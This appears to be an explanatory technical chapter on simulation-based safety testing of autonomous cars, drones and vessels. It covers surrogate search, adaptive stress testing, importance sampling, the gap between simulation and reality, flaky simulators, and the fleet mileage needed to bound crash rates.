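Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, list the common measures of danger for cars, including the number of collisions, departures from the lane, following too closely, and time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if it kept its speed and path. It is 2 seconds for a car that is 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second. The number of collisions is a poor guide for a search because it is zero for every run in the table except the last, so it wouldn't show that run 5 was closer to a crash than run 1.

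Temporal logic can turn more complicated requirements into scores. It expresses conditions such as "always" and "within one second", and its robustness value measures how far a run is from violating them. "Always" takes a minimum over time, so for "the car always stays at least 1 metre away", the robustness is the smallest value of distance minus 1 over the whole run. "Within" takes a maximum, so for "the car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared within a second of the pedestrian entering the lane", the robustness is the largest value of braking minus 3 during that second. If the car reaches only 1 metre per second squared, the robustness is −2, so the run violates the requirement.

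### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a fast model that predicts the score from the scenario parameters. The generator trains it on runs of the full simulator, uses it to rate thousands of new scenarios, and simulates only those with the worst predicted scores. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a safe run, the generator skips that scenario and misses the failure, whereas a wrongly predicted crash only wastes one simulation.

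In 2022 Fitash Ul Haq, Donghwan Shin and Lionel Briand used the CARLA simulator to search for violations of several safety requirements at once in Pylot, a driving system with several deep networks. They used surrogate models to choose which scenarios to simulate. Their search found violations more effectively and efficiently than random search and established search algorithms that don't use surrogates.

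Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues studied how well a model can predict test outcomes for the lane-keeping system of another simulator, BeamNG. They took a balanced sample of 6,122 tests from a dataset of more than 32,000 roads produced by evolutionary and similar generators. Predictions of whether the car would leave its lane were best when the model received both the shape of the road and measurements of the car's behaviour. Those measurements require running the test, so a tester has only the shape of a new road, although measurements from an earlier software version could help when testing an update.

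### Reinforcement learning and adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far set all parameters before a run. A reinforcement learning agent can instead choose actions during the run, such as making another car brake, and learn from rewards which actions lead to a crash. Chengjie Lu and colleagues used this approach in *DeepCollision* (2022) to change the surroundings of a car driven by Baidu's Apollo system. *DeepCollision* caused more collisions than random changes or a greedy method that looked only at the next step.

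A tester that gets a reward only for crashes may learn to make pedestrians sprint into the side of the car. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. At each step $t$ the tester chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. A typical total reward is

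$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ C + k\,m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance $x_t$ in the current state $s_t$, and $m$ is the smallest distance to the obstacle. The large constant $C$ makes any plausible failure score higher than no failure, and the term $km$ rewards near misses, which guides the search before it finds a failure.

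Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one crash requires a sudden leap with probability 0.001 and two ordinary steps with probability 0.5 each, and another requires three mildly unusual steps with probability 0.1 each. The first has probability 0.00025 and the second 0.001, so the tester ranks the second higher. The ranking's accuracy depends on how well the model captures the behavior of pedestrians and sensors.

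Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. They compared two ways of maximising the reward, deep reinforcement learning and a tree search. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator. The car followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for speed and distance, so the only neural network in the experiment was the one searching for failures.

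### Generative models

Search methods vary the parameters that an engineer has listed, and a language model can also propose situations that nobody thought to list. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real crash in such a situation. A drone was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog crossed their path. The drone switched to following the dog and hit a tree.

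Their tool draws on 205 incident reports and descriptions. A developer enters a goal, such as testing a search for a missing hiker, and one model writes a description of the surroundings, mission and properties to check. After a person reviews the description, other models write the mission file and simulator settings. Fixed rules reject invalid values, such as wind above 50 miles per hour or flight above 400 feet, and send the file back for correction. The rules can't establish whether a valid scenario is plausible or likely to expose a fault.

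For cars, *ChatScene* (2024) uses a language model to write traffic scenarios and then converts them into programs for the CARLA simulator. Its scenarios caused 15% more collisions than those of the leading earlier methods. Research networks trained by reinforcement learning drove the cars, so the figure may not apply to commercial systems. Luciano Baresi and colleagues (2025) instead used diffusion models, which build images by removing noise step by step, to redraw a simulator's camera images in new weather or surroundings while the car drove. They discarded images in which the road had changed, and found failures that the simulator's own conditions had not produced.

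Song and colleagues surveyed generative AI methods and identified 27 limitations. Common ones are that the methods need a lot of computing power and perform poorly on data that is rare in training. Poor performance on rare data is a problem for safety testing, where rare situations matter most.

### Placing obstacles in front of a drone

The annual UAV Testing Competition lets researchers compare test generators on the same task. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh et al., 2024) sets out the rules of the first edition. A simulated drone must fly a given route using the open-source autopilot PX4 and its obstacle avoidance module, PX4-Avoidance. A generator may place up to four boxes in a marked area. The boxes must be taller than the flight height, must not overlap, and must leave the drone a safe way through. A test succeeds if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box.

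Each generator had 200 simulations per route. The organisers then drew up to 20 of its reported tests at random and ran each five times. A run earned 5 points for a distance below 0.25 metres, 2 points below 1 metre and 1 point below 1.5 metres. The score for a test was

$$\frac{10 \times \text{average points}}{(\text{number of boxes})^2 \times \text{flight time in minutes}}$$

A two-minute flight that ends in a crash every time therefore scores 6.25 with two boxes but 2.8 with three. The rule gives higher scores to simpler tests, which are also easier to rebuild outdoors.

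WOGAN-UAV won in 2024 with 53.69 points over six routes. It trains a generative adversarial network to produce new tests similar to those that have failed. TUMB, a tree search, came close with 52.00, while the baseline, an existing method, scored 9.67. TAIiST, the only entry that used a language model, came last with 5.81.

PX4-Avoidance doesn't appear to contain a neural network. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) reports that it plans with 3DVFH*, a conventional algorithm that searches a tree of possible paths using depth measurements from a stereo camera. The test generators need only the drone's flight path, so they could test a drone with a neural controller in the same way. But a trained network may fail in quite different situations from the ones they found for this planner.

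Shrinah and Eder's generator won in 2025. It places the first box across the route off-centre, so the drone goes round the short end. A second box, perpendicular to the first and 1.75 times as long, then forces the drone into a tight S-bend. The generator screens each random variation of this layout in a fast simulator and runs it in the full simulator only if the predicted distance is below 1.5 metres.

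The fast simulator runs the real planner but simplifies the flight by moving the drone in straight steps, with a top speed of 3 metres per second and a maximum turn rate of 13.5 degrees per second. It also doesn't wait for real time to pass between planning calculations. A calculation took about 8 milliseconds, whereas PX4 plans every 100 milliseconds. Shrinah and Eder report a speedup of one order of magnitude. Shrinah and Bennett (2025) report a larger one in *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, with 1,000 tests taking about 1.5 hours, compared with 100 hours in the full simulator. They also trained a neural network to imitate the fast simulator, which cut the time to 65 seconds.

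Their slides give the 2025 results. The organisers ran at most 20 tests per generator on each of three routes, and the table gives totals across the routes. "Critical" means the drone came within 1.5 metres. Lower ranking values are better.

| Generator | Tests submitted | Critical when rerun | Failure score | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random (Shrinah and Eder) | 114 | 24 | 17.26 | 6.50 |
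| Evolv-1 | 116 | 20 | 13.04 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 17 | 2 | 1.95 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 216 | 40 | 4.52 | 12.00 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | 70 | 15 | 6.21 | 12.00 |
| OptObstacles | 12 | 1 | 0.44 | 13.25 |

*TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes a tool that uses a form of reinforcement learning to place boxes in test layouts. The competition's ranking gave failures three times the weight of diversity. TGen-UQ still took third place with only two critical tests, because its layouts overlapped very little. PALM had 40 critical tests but finished behind TGen-UQ because many of its layouts were alike.

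### A surrogate that works on several routes

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, trained a surrogate on the full simulator for a single straight flight. The surrogate takes five numbers for each of two boxes and predicts the drone's smallest distance to a box. On each other route, they picked the segment with the largest usable area for boxes around it, then rotated and shifted the route to line this segment up with the training flight. The same surrogate could therefore rate tests for every route.

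The random generator produced 265 critical tests in 2,716 simulations, or about 10%. Of the 900 simulations selected with the surrogate on the three competition routes, 375 were critical, or 42%. This comparison excludes the original 2,716 simulations, which supplied the surrogate's training and validation data. If they are included, it took 3,616 simulations to find the 375 critical tests on the competition routes, which is again about 10%. The surrogate therefore saves simulations only if testers use it for many more routes or tests.

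Its predictions were also much less accurate on other routes. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.50 metres on the validation tests but 1.35, 0.71 and 1.46 metres on the three competition routes. The two larger errors are close to the 1.5-metre limit. The route with the 0.71-metre error crosses the obstacle area once, as in the training flight, while the others cross it two or three times, so the drone can meet the same box again.

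The 2026 competition had two venues. According to ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, each venue ranks its own entrants. Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the results for three shared routes and added their own method, so the next table is not an official ranking. Input diversity measures how much the boxes vary, and output diversity measures how much the flight paths vary. Both columns are averages over the routes.

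| Generator | Critical when rerun | Input diversity | Output diversity | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 29.6 | 2.2 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 10.4 | 25.8 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | 21 of 53 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 9.75 |

Shrinah and colleagues' method produced the most varied boxes but the least varied flights. They suggest the flights varied little because the boxes were small and always lay in a similar area around the route, so the drone kept making similar small detours. When they scored the same tests by the 2025 rules against that year's generators, their method came first.

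### A vessel and the collision regulations

Ships must avoid each other and follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs). When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, for example, each must turn to starboard (right). An autonomous vessel that turns left and passes 500 metres clear breaks this rule, but a score based on distance alone would rate the run as very safe.

*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Tobias Torben and colleagues, 2022) tests the collision avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel against separate temporal-logic requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and following the COLREGs. To write the COLREGs as formulas, engineers must choose numbers, because the regulations require "early" and "substantial" action without specifying how early or how large.

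The surrogate, a Gaussian process, predicts the robustness of each untested encounter and how uncertain that prediction is. The method picks encounters to simulate that have low predicted robustness or high uncertainty. For example, two encounters might both have a predicted robustness of 40 metres, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 metres. Three standard deviations below the prediction is 10 metres for the first and −20 metres for the second, so the second still needs to be simulated.

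The search stops when it finds a violation or when the whole parameter range is safe at the chosen confidence level. In the case study, it found violations of some requirements and reached the confidence level for other requirements. Some of the violations would have been hard to find by hand. Reaching the confidence level does not prove that the system is safe. A Gaussian process usually assumes that similar encounters have similar scores, and a vessel that suddenly switches from passing on one side to the other can break that assumption.

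### Which failures are worth finding

Many of the crashes in a long list may come from the same fault. The 2024 competition lowered a generator's score if its flight paths were almost identical, and later editions also compared the boxes. Neither measure counts faults, because the same line of code may cause very different flights to fail, and similar flights may fail for different reasons. An engineer has to trace the cause of each crash to tell which ones share a fault.

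Some crashes are unavoidable. In the pedestrian example, a car at 14 metres per second that brakes the instant she appears stops within 12.25 metres. She is always at least 25 metres away, so every failure in the permitted ranges is avoidable. If the range went down to 10 metres and she walked at 2 metres per second, even this ideal car would hit her at 6 metres per second. Such a crash may show that cars should drive more slowly past parked vans, but it provides little information about the network that detects her. Anthony Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that adaptive stress testing tended to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same types of failure. They changed the reward to favour failures that differed from earlier ones and in which the car had behaved improperly.

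A failure also has to be physically possible. A search exploits anything that lowers the score, including simulated pedestrians who accelerate as fast as sprinters and errors in the simulator's physics. The most direct check is to repeat the test outside the simulator. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) did this for SaFUZZ, a tool that searches for faults in how a drone system moves from one state to another. SaFUZZ found several points of failure that the developers had missed, and field tests with physical drones validated the outcomes.

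Even without such errors, the same test can pass once and fail the next time. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues saw this in more than 5,000 simulated PX4 flights (*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, 2025). The planner, sensors and simulator all involve some randomness, and in borderline tests the drone may go round the boxes on either side. Repeating each test helps, but averaging the results can hide a crash. Shrinah and colleagues count a test as critical if the smallest distance, averaged over three runs, is below 1.5 metres. One crash (0 metres) and two runs at 2.5 metres average 1.67 metres, so that test would not count as critical.

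### Why the number of failures is not a failure rate

In the drone results, the share of critical tests rose from 10% to 42% when a surrogate chose them, even though the autopilot was the same throughout. The share therefore depends heavily on the search method and doesn't directly measure how dangerous the autopilot is. Even the 10% comes from layouts designed to obstruct the drone, which it might rarely or never meet in real use.

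In the pedestrian example, a good search could return 60 collisions in 100 runs even though only 2.3% of the combinations violate the property. The 2.3% is not the failure rate on the road either, because it is calculated as if every speed and distance were equally likely. If drivers mostly pass parked vans at 8 to 10 metres per second, the true rate could be far lower, since no combination with a speed below 10 violates the property. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often each situation occurs and correcting for how the search picked its tests.

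A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret. In 2024 the generator CAMBA scored zero on one drone route, although it came third overall. DeepHyperion-UAV and TUMB found failures on that route with the same budget of 200 simulations.

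## Estimating failure rates in simulation, and checking simulators against reality

Engineers define a car's failure probability over a distribution of traffic situations. Let $x$ stand for everything that can vary in a run, such as speeds, distances and other drivers' actions, and let $P(x)$ be its probability on the road. If $I(x)$ is 1 when the run fails and 0 when it doesn't, the failure probability is the average of $I$ over real traffic:

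$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,I(x)\,]$$

The 2.3% failure probability in the example of the pedestrian behind a parked van assumes that every speed from 8 to 14 metres per second is equally likely. A violation can occur only at about 11 metres per second or more, the upper half of that range. Suppose only 1% of real drivers pass the van that fast, with speeds spread evenly within each half of the range. The failure probability is then 50 times lower, or 0.046%, although the car's software is the same.

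### Plain sampling

The simplest estimate comes from drawing $n$ situations from $P$, simulating each one and taking the share that fail:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i), \qquad \text{relative standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% always requires about 100 failures. If the true failure probability is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs, or about 190 years on a single computer at one minute per run.

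Showing only that a failure rate is low takes fewer runs than estimating the rate. If 300 random runs produce no failures, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and three million runs without a failure lower that limit to about one in a million.

### Importance sampling

Testers can instead draw situations from an altered distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then correct for the change. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ shows how:

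$$p = \sum_x I(x)\,P(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,[\,I(x)\,W(x)\,], \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

Each failure now counts as its weight $W$ instead of 1. In the pedestrian example, half the tests use speeds that only 1% of drivers reach, so each failure has weight $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. Multiplying 2.3% by 0.02 gives 0.046% again.

For the one-in-a-million case, suppose failures occur in a share $f = 1\%$ of runs under $q$ and each has weight $w = 0.0001$. Their product is one in a million, as it should be. A run contributes $w$ with probability $f$ and otherwise nothing, so its mean is $fw$ and its variance is $w^2 f(1-f)$. The relative standard error of $n$ runs is therefore

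$$\frac{\sqrt{w^2 f(1-f)/n}}{fw} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{nf}}$$

Setting this to 10% gives $n = 0.99/(0.01 \times 0.01) = 9{,}900$. That is about 10,000 times fewer runs than plain sampling needs.

In practice the weights differ from one failure to the next, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The problem is worse in long runs, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per time step. If the altered distribution raises the average squared weight by 10% at each step, 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000. A good $q$ therefore changes only a few time steps and leaves the rest as they are in real traffic, which keeps their ratios at exactly 1.

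### How a failure mode can stay hidden

Importance sampling is correct on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every situation that can occur and can fail. That condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a car has two faults:

- It brakes too late when another car cuts in. This causes a crash in one run in a million.
- It overlooks a stopped car when a lorry ahead changes lanes. This causes nine crashes in a million runs.

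The testers know only about the first fault. Their $q$ raises cut-in crashes to 1% of runs, each with a weight of 0.0001. It also happens to reduce the second kind of crash to one run in ten million, and each of those crashes would have a weight of 90.

In 9,900 runs, the chance of seeing the second kind even once is about 0.1%. The testers will almost certainly report a probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10%, while the true value is ten in a million. They compute the standard error from the same runs, so it doesn't reveal the missing crashes either. (In the rare campaign that does include such a crash, it adds $90/9{,}900$, or about 0.9%, to the estimate. That is how the method comes out right on average.)

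Drawing a tenth of the runs from real traffic would cap every weight at 10, but a crash of the second kind would still appear in only about one in a million runs. Testers have to find such failures first, using the search methods from the previous section, and then give them enough probability in $q$.

### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 to estimate how often structures fail. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a car, the first level might be the 10% of runs with the smallest gaps to an obstacle, the second the worst 10% of those, and so on. If the sixth level is exactly the set of runs that end in a collision, the probability of a collision is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

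The method fills each level by making small random changes to runs that have already reached it. It keeps the changed runs that still qualify, using a rule that favours situations common in real traffic. With 1,000 independent runs at each of six levels, the relative standard error would be about 23%. The real error is larger because the changed runs resemble the originals. Like a search that follows falling scores, the method can also miss crashes that have no near misses leading up to them.

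### Background traffic that learns when to be dangerous

In the best-known use of importance sampling for automated cars, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around the car to create rare dangerous encounters (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

Their traffic models come from large records of human driving collected by two programmes at the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, a model assigns each surrounding vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. A formula then identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest danger and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. All other vehicles drive naturally, so the weight stays the same at most moments.

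The network learns from a penalty for each crash, and the penalty is larger when the network had made that crash unlikely. Almost no simulated driving leads to a crash, so ordinary reinforcement learning has very little to learn from. Feng and colleagues used what they call dense learning, which removes the moments when no manoeuvre could noticeably change the risk and joins up the rest. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained with dense learning learned to cause crashes, while the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

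They also had a problem with hidden failures. A network that trains on crashes from its own traffic can reduce its penalties by no longer causing the crashes that are hard to evaluate. When they trained a network this way, the crash rate estimated from its traffic was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% probability. The crashes then kept appearing in the data, so the network could lower its penalties only by making those crashes more likely.

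Their basic simulation was a drive of 400 metres on a two-lane highway. They stopped when the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% of the estimate to either side:

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed for this precision | 190 million | 91,000 on average |
| Runs simulated for the full comparison | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Share of runs that crashed | 0.0000158% | 0.321% |

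Testing in the trained traffic was therefore about 2,100 times faster. If every crash had had the same weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, so the weights must have varied a lot. After weighting, the crash rates agreed with those in natural traffic, both overall and by type of crash, but the natural runs contained only about 37 crashes, too few to check the rarer types closely. Across other highway lengths and lane counts, the speedup ranged from 940 to 2,300 times, and at a simulated German roundabout it was 2,370 times.

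For the physical tests, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban track at Mcity, both in Michigan. The other cars were virtual. A traffic simulator moved them in response to the real car and radioed their positions to it, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

The estimates reached the 30% precision after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues estimated that natural traffic would require 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively, so the speedup was on the order of 100,000. This speedup isn't comparable with the 2,100 in simulation. With the detailed traffic models, even the accelerated method would have needed about 10,000 laps, so they used simpler formulas for car-following and lane changes on the tracks. It was also infeasible to check the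 result by driving 25 million laps.

The car also received the other vehicles' positions directly, so it didn't have to detect them. The test covered planning, control and the physical motion of a real car, but not whether a network would overlook cars in camera images.

### What the estimate assumes about human drivers

Errors in the traffic model cause errors in the weights. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, every crash that begins with a cut-in has half the weight it should have. If a crash requires three rare manoeuvres and the model assumes half the true probability for each, the crash's weight is one-eighth of what it should be. The confidence interval doesn't account for these errors, because it measures only the error from using a limited number of runs.

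In Feng and colleagues' models, each driver's next manoeuvre depends only on the current positions and speeds, so a driver who has been impatient for the last minute is no more likely to cut in than one who has just arrived at the same spot. The study varies the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and leaves weather and other conditions to later work. The driving records come from one university's programmes, and drivers elsewhere may behave differently.

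The altered distribution also depends on the car used in training, so it may rarely expose another car's weaknesses. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model without retraining the traffic, and testing was still about 1,000 times faster than in natural traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends dense learning to testing environments that adapt to the vehicle.

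### The same network in a model car and its digital twin

All these estimates also assume that a run would have the same outcome on the road as in the simulator. The difference between a simulated run and its real counterpart is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. A simulator causes false confidence when it misses a real failure, and a false alarm when it reports a failure that doesn't happen in reality.

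One survey found 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 76% of them try to reduce it. Only 61 report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. So a typical study might show that simulated images look more realistic without showing that the simulated car crashes where a real one would.

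*Mind the Gap!*, by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), is one of the most direct comparisons of simulated and real driving. They used a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale model car, on an 11-metre indoor track, and built a copy of the car, room and track in a simulator. Three kinds of steering network drove the car both on the real track and in the simulator. Each kind had one version trained on real images and another on simulated ones, so some of the differences between real and simulated driving may come from the training.

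In normal conditions, every network drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The networks' steering angles showed no statistically significant difference between simulation and the real world. Comparing only these outputs would have missed that the real car drove less smoothly and that the car's position across the track differed, by an amount that ranged from negligible to large depending on the network.

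The authors then disturbed the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each. They also used adversarial patterns designed to push the steering to one side. Each combination got one lap in each world:

| Disturbance | World | Stayed on the track | Left it and recovered | Left it for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption (285 laps each) | simulated | 88 | 45 | 152 |
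| | physical | 79 | 15 | 191 |
| Adversarial (36 laps each) | simulated | 4 | 4 | 28 |
| | physical | 14 | 0 | 22 |

The totals look fairly similar for corruptions, but individual tests often disagreed. Stocco and colleagues scored each lap by how badly and how early the car failed. The score was the same in simulation and reality for 58% of the corruptions, worse in reality for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%. They list 86 corruptions that the simulated car handled without leaving the track. The real car failed on 25 of these (29%), so the simulation gave false confidence. The adversarial patterns caused false alarms instead. Of the 36 patterns, 16 were worse in simulation and none was worse in reality. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts these precise patterns.

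The 29% is not an estimate for full-size cars in traffic, because the tests used a slow model car on an empty track and the corruptions were often severe. Each test also consisted of only one lap in each world, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation that would also appear if the same lap were repeated in the same world.

### Simulators that disagree with themselves

That variation can be large. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) shows a car avoiding a bicycle in one run of a simulated test and hitting it in another run of the same test. Testers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail with no change to the software.

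They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for a fifth, slower one, and ran every test ten times. They checked up to four requirements separately: staying in the lane, keeping clear of other cars, keeping clear of fixed objects, and arriving in time.

| Simulator | Driving software | Tests whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | built-in conventional controller | 4–16%, depending on the requirement |
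| CARLA | Pylot, separate modules with networks | 0–6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, one end-to-end network | 0–40% |
| BeamNG | built-in driver, with traffic | 22–74% |
| BeamNG | built-in driver, empty road | 1% |

The scores behind the verdicts varied noticeably in 4% to 98% of the tests. (The paper's introduction gives the upper figure as 68%, but its detailed results support 98%.)

Amini and colleagues then watched videos of 40 flaky tests. Only one showed something physically impossible, with the streets disappearing from under the car. In 11, the vehicles became unstable, and in eight of these the car began to spin on the spot. The other 28 showed plausible variations, such as a slight change in traffic light timing that made the car behave differently.

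Random variation between runs is acceptable when estimating a failure rate, since real traffic varies too. The sampling formulas still work if $I(x_i)$ is the result of a single run, because the average then includes the randomness. Taking the worst of several repeats inflates the rate. In 1,000 tests of Pylot's distance to other cars, single runs found 19 failures, but counting the worst of ten runs gave 66. Using the worst run helps find faults, but here it made the failure rate look more than three times as high.

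Discarding flaky tests makes the estimated failure rate too low. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. This is reasonable when building a dataset. But if 20 tests in 1,000 fail half the time and the rest never fail, the failure rate is 1%, and discarding those 20 would reduce the estimate to zero.

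The amount of variation also depends on the simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in the CARLA simulator and none were in MetaDrive. Repeatable results are not evidence that a simulator is realistic, because it can produce the same wrong result every time.

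One response is to run each test in several simulators and put more trust in failures they agree on. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes an earlier framework, digital siblings, that does this with two simulators. Agreement helps filter out the quirks of a single simulator, but it does not protect against errors the simulators share, such as camera images that are cleaner than real ones.

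### Worlds reconstructed from recordings

A newer approach builds the simulated world from recordings of a real street. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested it with a full-size Volkswagen Passat fitted with sensors. A DAVE-2-type network steered the car along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich, with three bends and parked cars, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 kilometres per hour.

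Researchers rebuilt a street in the CARLA driving simulator from a recording, then replaced its graphics with Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and can draw the scene from new viewpoints. The network drove three times in each version of the street.

With plain CARLA images, the car failed all three runs after 20% to 23% of the route, leaving the road twice and crashing once. The real car completed all three runs, so these failures were false alarms. With the reconstructed images, the car also completed all three.

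The reconstructed and real paths still differed, with a Fréchet distance of 2.22 metres between them. This is the largest gap between the two paths when they are matched from start to finish as closely as possible. The real car never left the study's driving corridor, but the simulated car was outside it for 67.3% of the drive, by about half a metre on average during that time. The simulated car also steered more smoothly, with an average jitter of 0.87 radians per second compared with 1.17 for the real car.

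This is good evidence that the appearance of the images caused the failures in plain CARLA, because the street's layout was the same in both simulations. It is weak evidence that the reconstruction predicts failures. The real car never failed, so the reconstruction had no failure to reproduce, and three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. The reconstructed street also had no other moving objects.

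Moving cars are difficult to reconstruct because a recording shows each one from only a few sides. If the self-driving car takes a different path in simulation, its camera may face a side that was never recorded, and errors in the rendered image can mislead the planner. *RECAST* (2026) generates complete 3D cars from the recorded images and measures how the choice of 3D model changes a planner's driving. The results show how sensitive the planner is to the way other cars are rendered, but not whether it would drive the same way on the real street.

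### How much error a failure rate can tolerate

For rare failures, false confidence matters far more than false alarms. Let $a$ be the share of simulated failures that wouldn't happen in reality, and $b$ the share of simulated passes that would fail in reality. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-a)\,p_{\text{sim}} + b\,(1 - p_{\text{sim}})$$

Suppose a simulation puts the failure probability at one in a million, but half of its failures are false alarms. The failures it correctly predicts then have a probability of 0.5 in a million. If the real system also fails in just one of every 100,000 runs that the simulator passes, these missed failures add about ten in a million, and the true probability is about ten times the estimate.

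Keeping this error below a tenth of the estimate would require $b$ to be under one in ten million. Showing this would take about 30 million randomly chosen physical tests without a single mismatch. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs, but on its own it does not reduce the number of physical tests.

Physical tests are more informative if engineers repeat the simulated passes that look most doubtful. Stocco and colleagues estimated each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and measuring how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty on the real track would have avoided 51% of the physical tests and still caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures. In the other four, the network's uncertainty in simulation was low, but the real car left the track and did not return.

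## Evidence from public roads and accident investigations

Records from deployed vehicles avoid the gap between simulation and reality because they come from real traffic. They cover the whole system, including the networks, the ordinary code around them, the sensors and any remote staff who help the car, so a crash rate doesn't show which part failed. A fleet also has to drive a very long way before its rate of rare crashes can be estimated reliably.

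### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Suppose a fleet has crashes of some kind at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If a rate makes that probability smaller than 5%, a clean record rules the rate out with 95% confidence. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives the highest rate that remains possible:

$$\lambda \le \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

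Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used this to work out how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they beat US drivers. The human rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a fatality rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013, would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during that time would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, because the 95% upper limit on the expected number of deaths would rise from 2.996 to 4.74.

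As with simulated runs, estimating a rate takes far more data than bounding it. To get within 20% of the true value with 95% confidence, a fleet needs about 96 events. Less severe outcomes are more common, so they need fewer miles:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event to beat it | Miles to estimate a similar rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
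| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A low rate of minor crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car that avoids minor crashes could still have a rare fault that appears at high speed.

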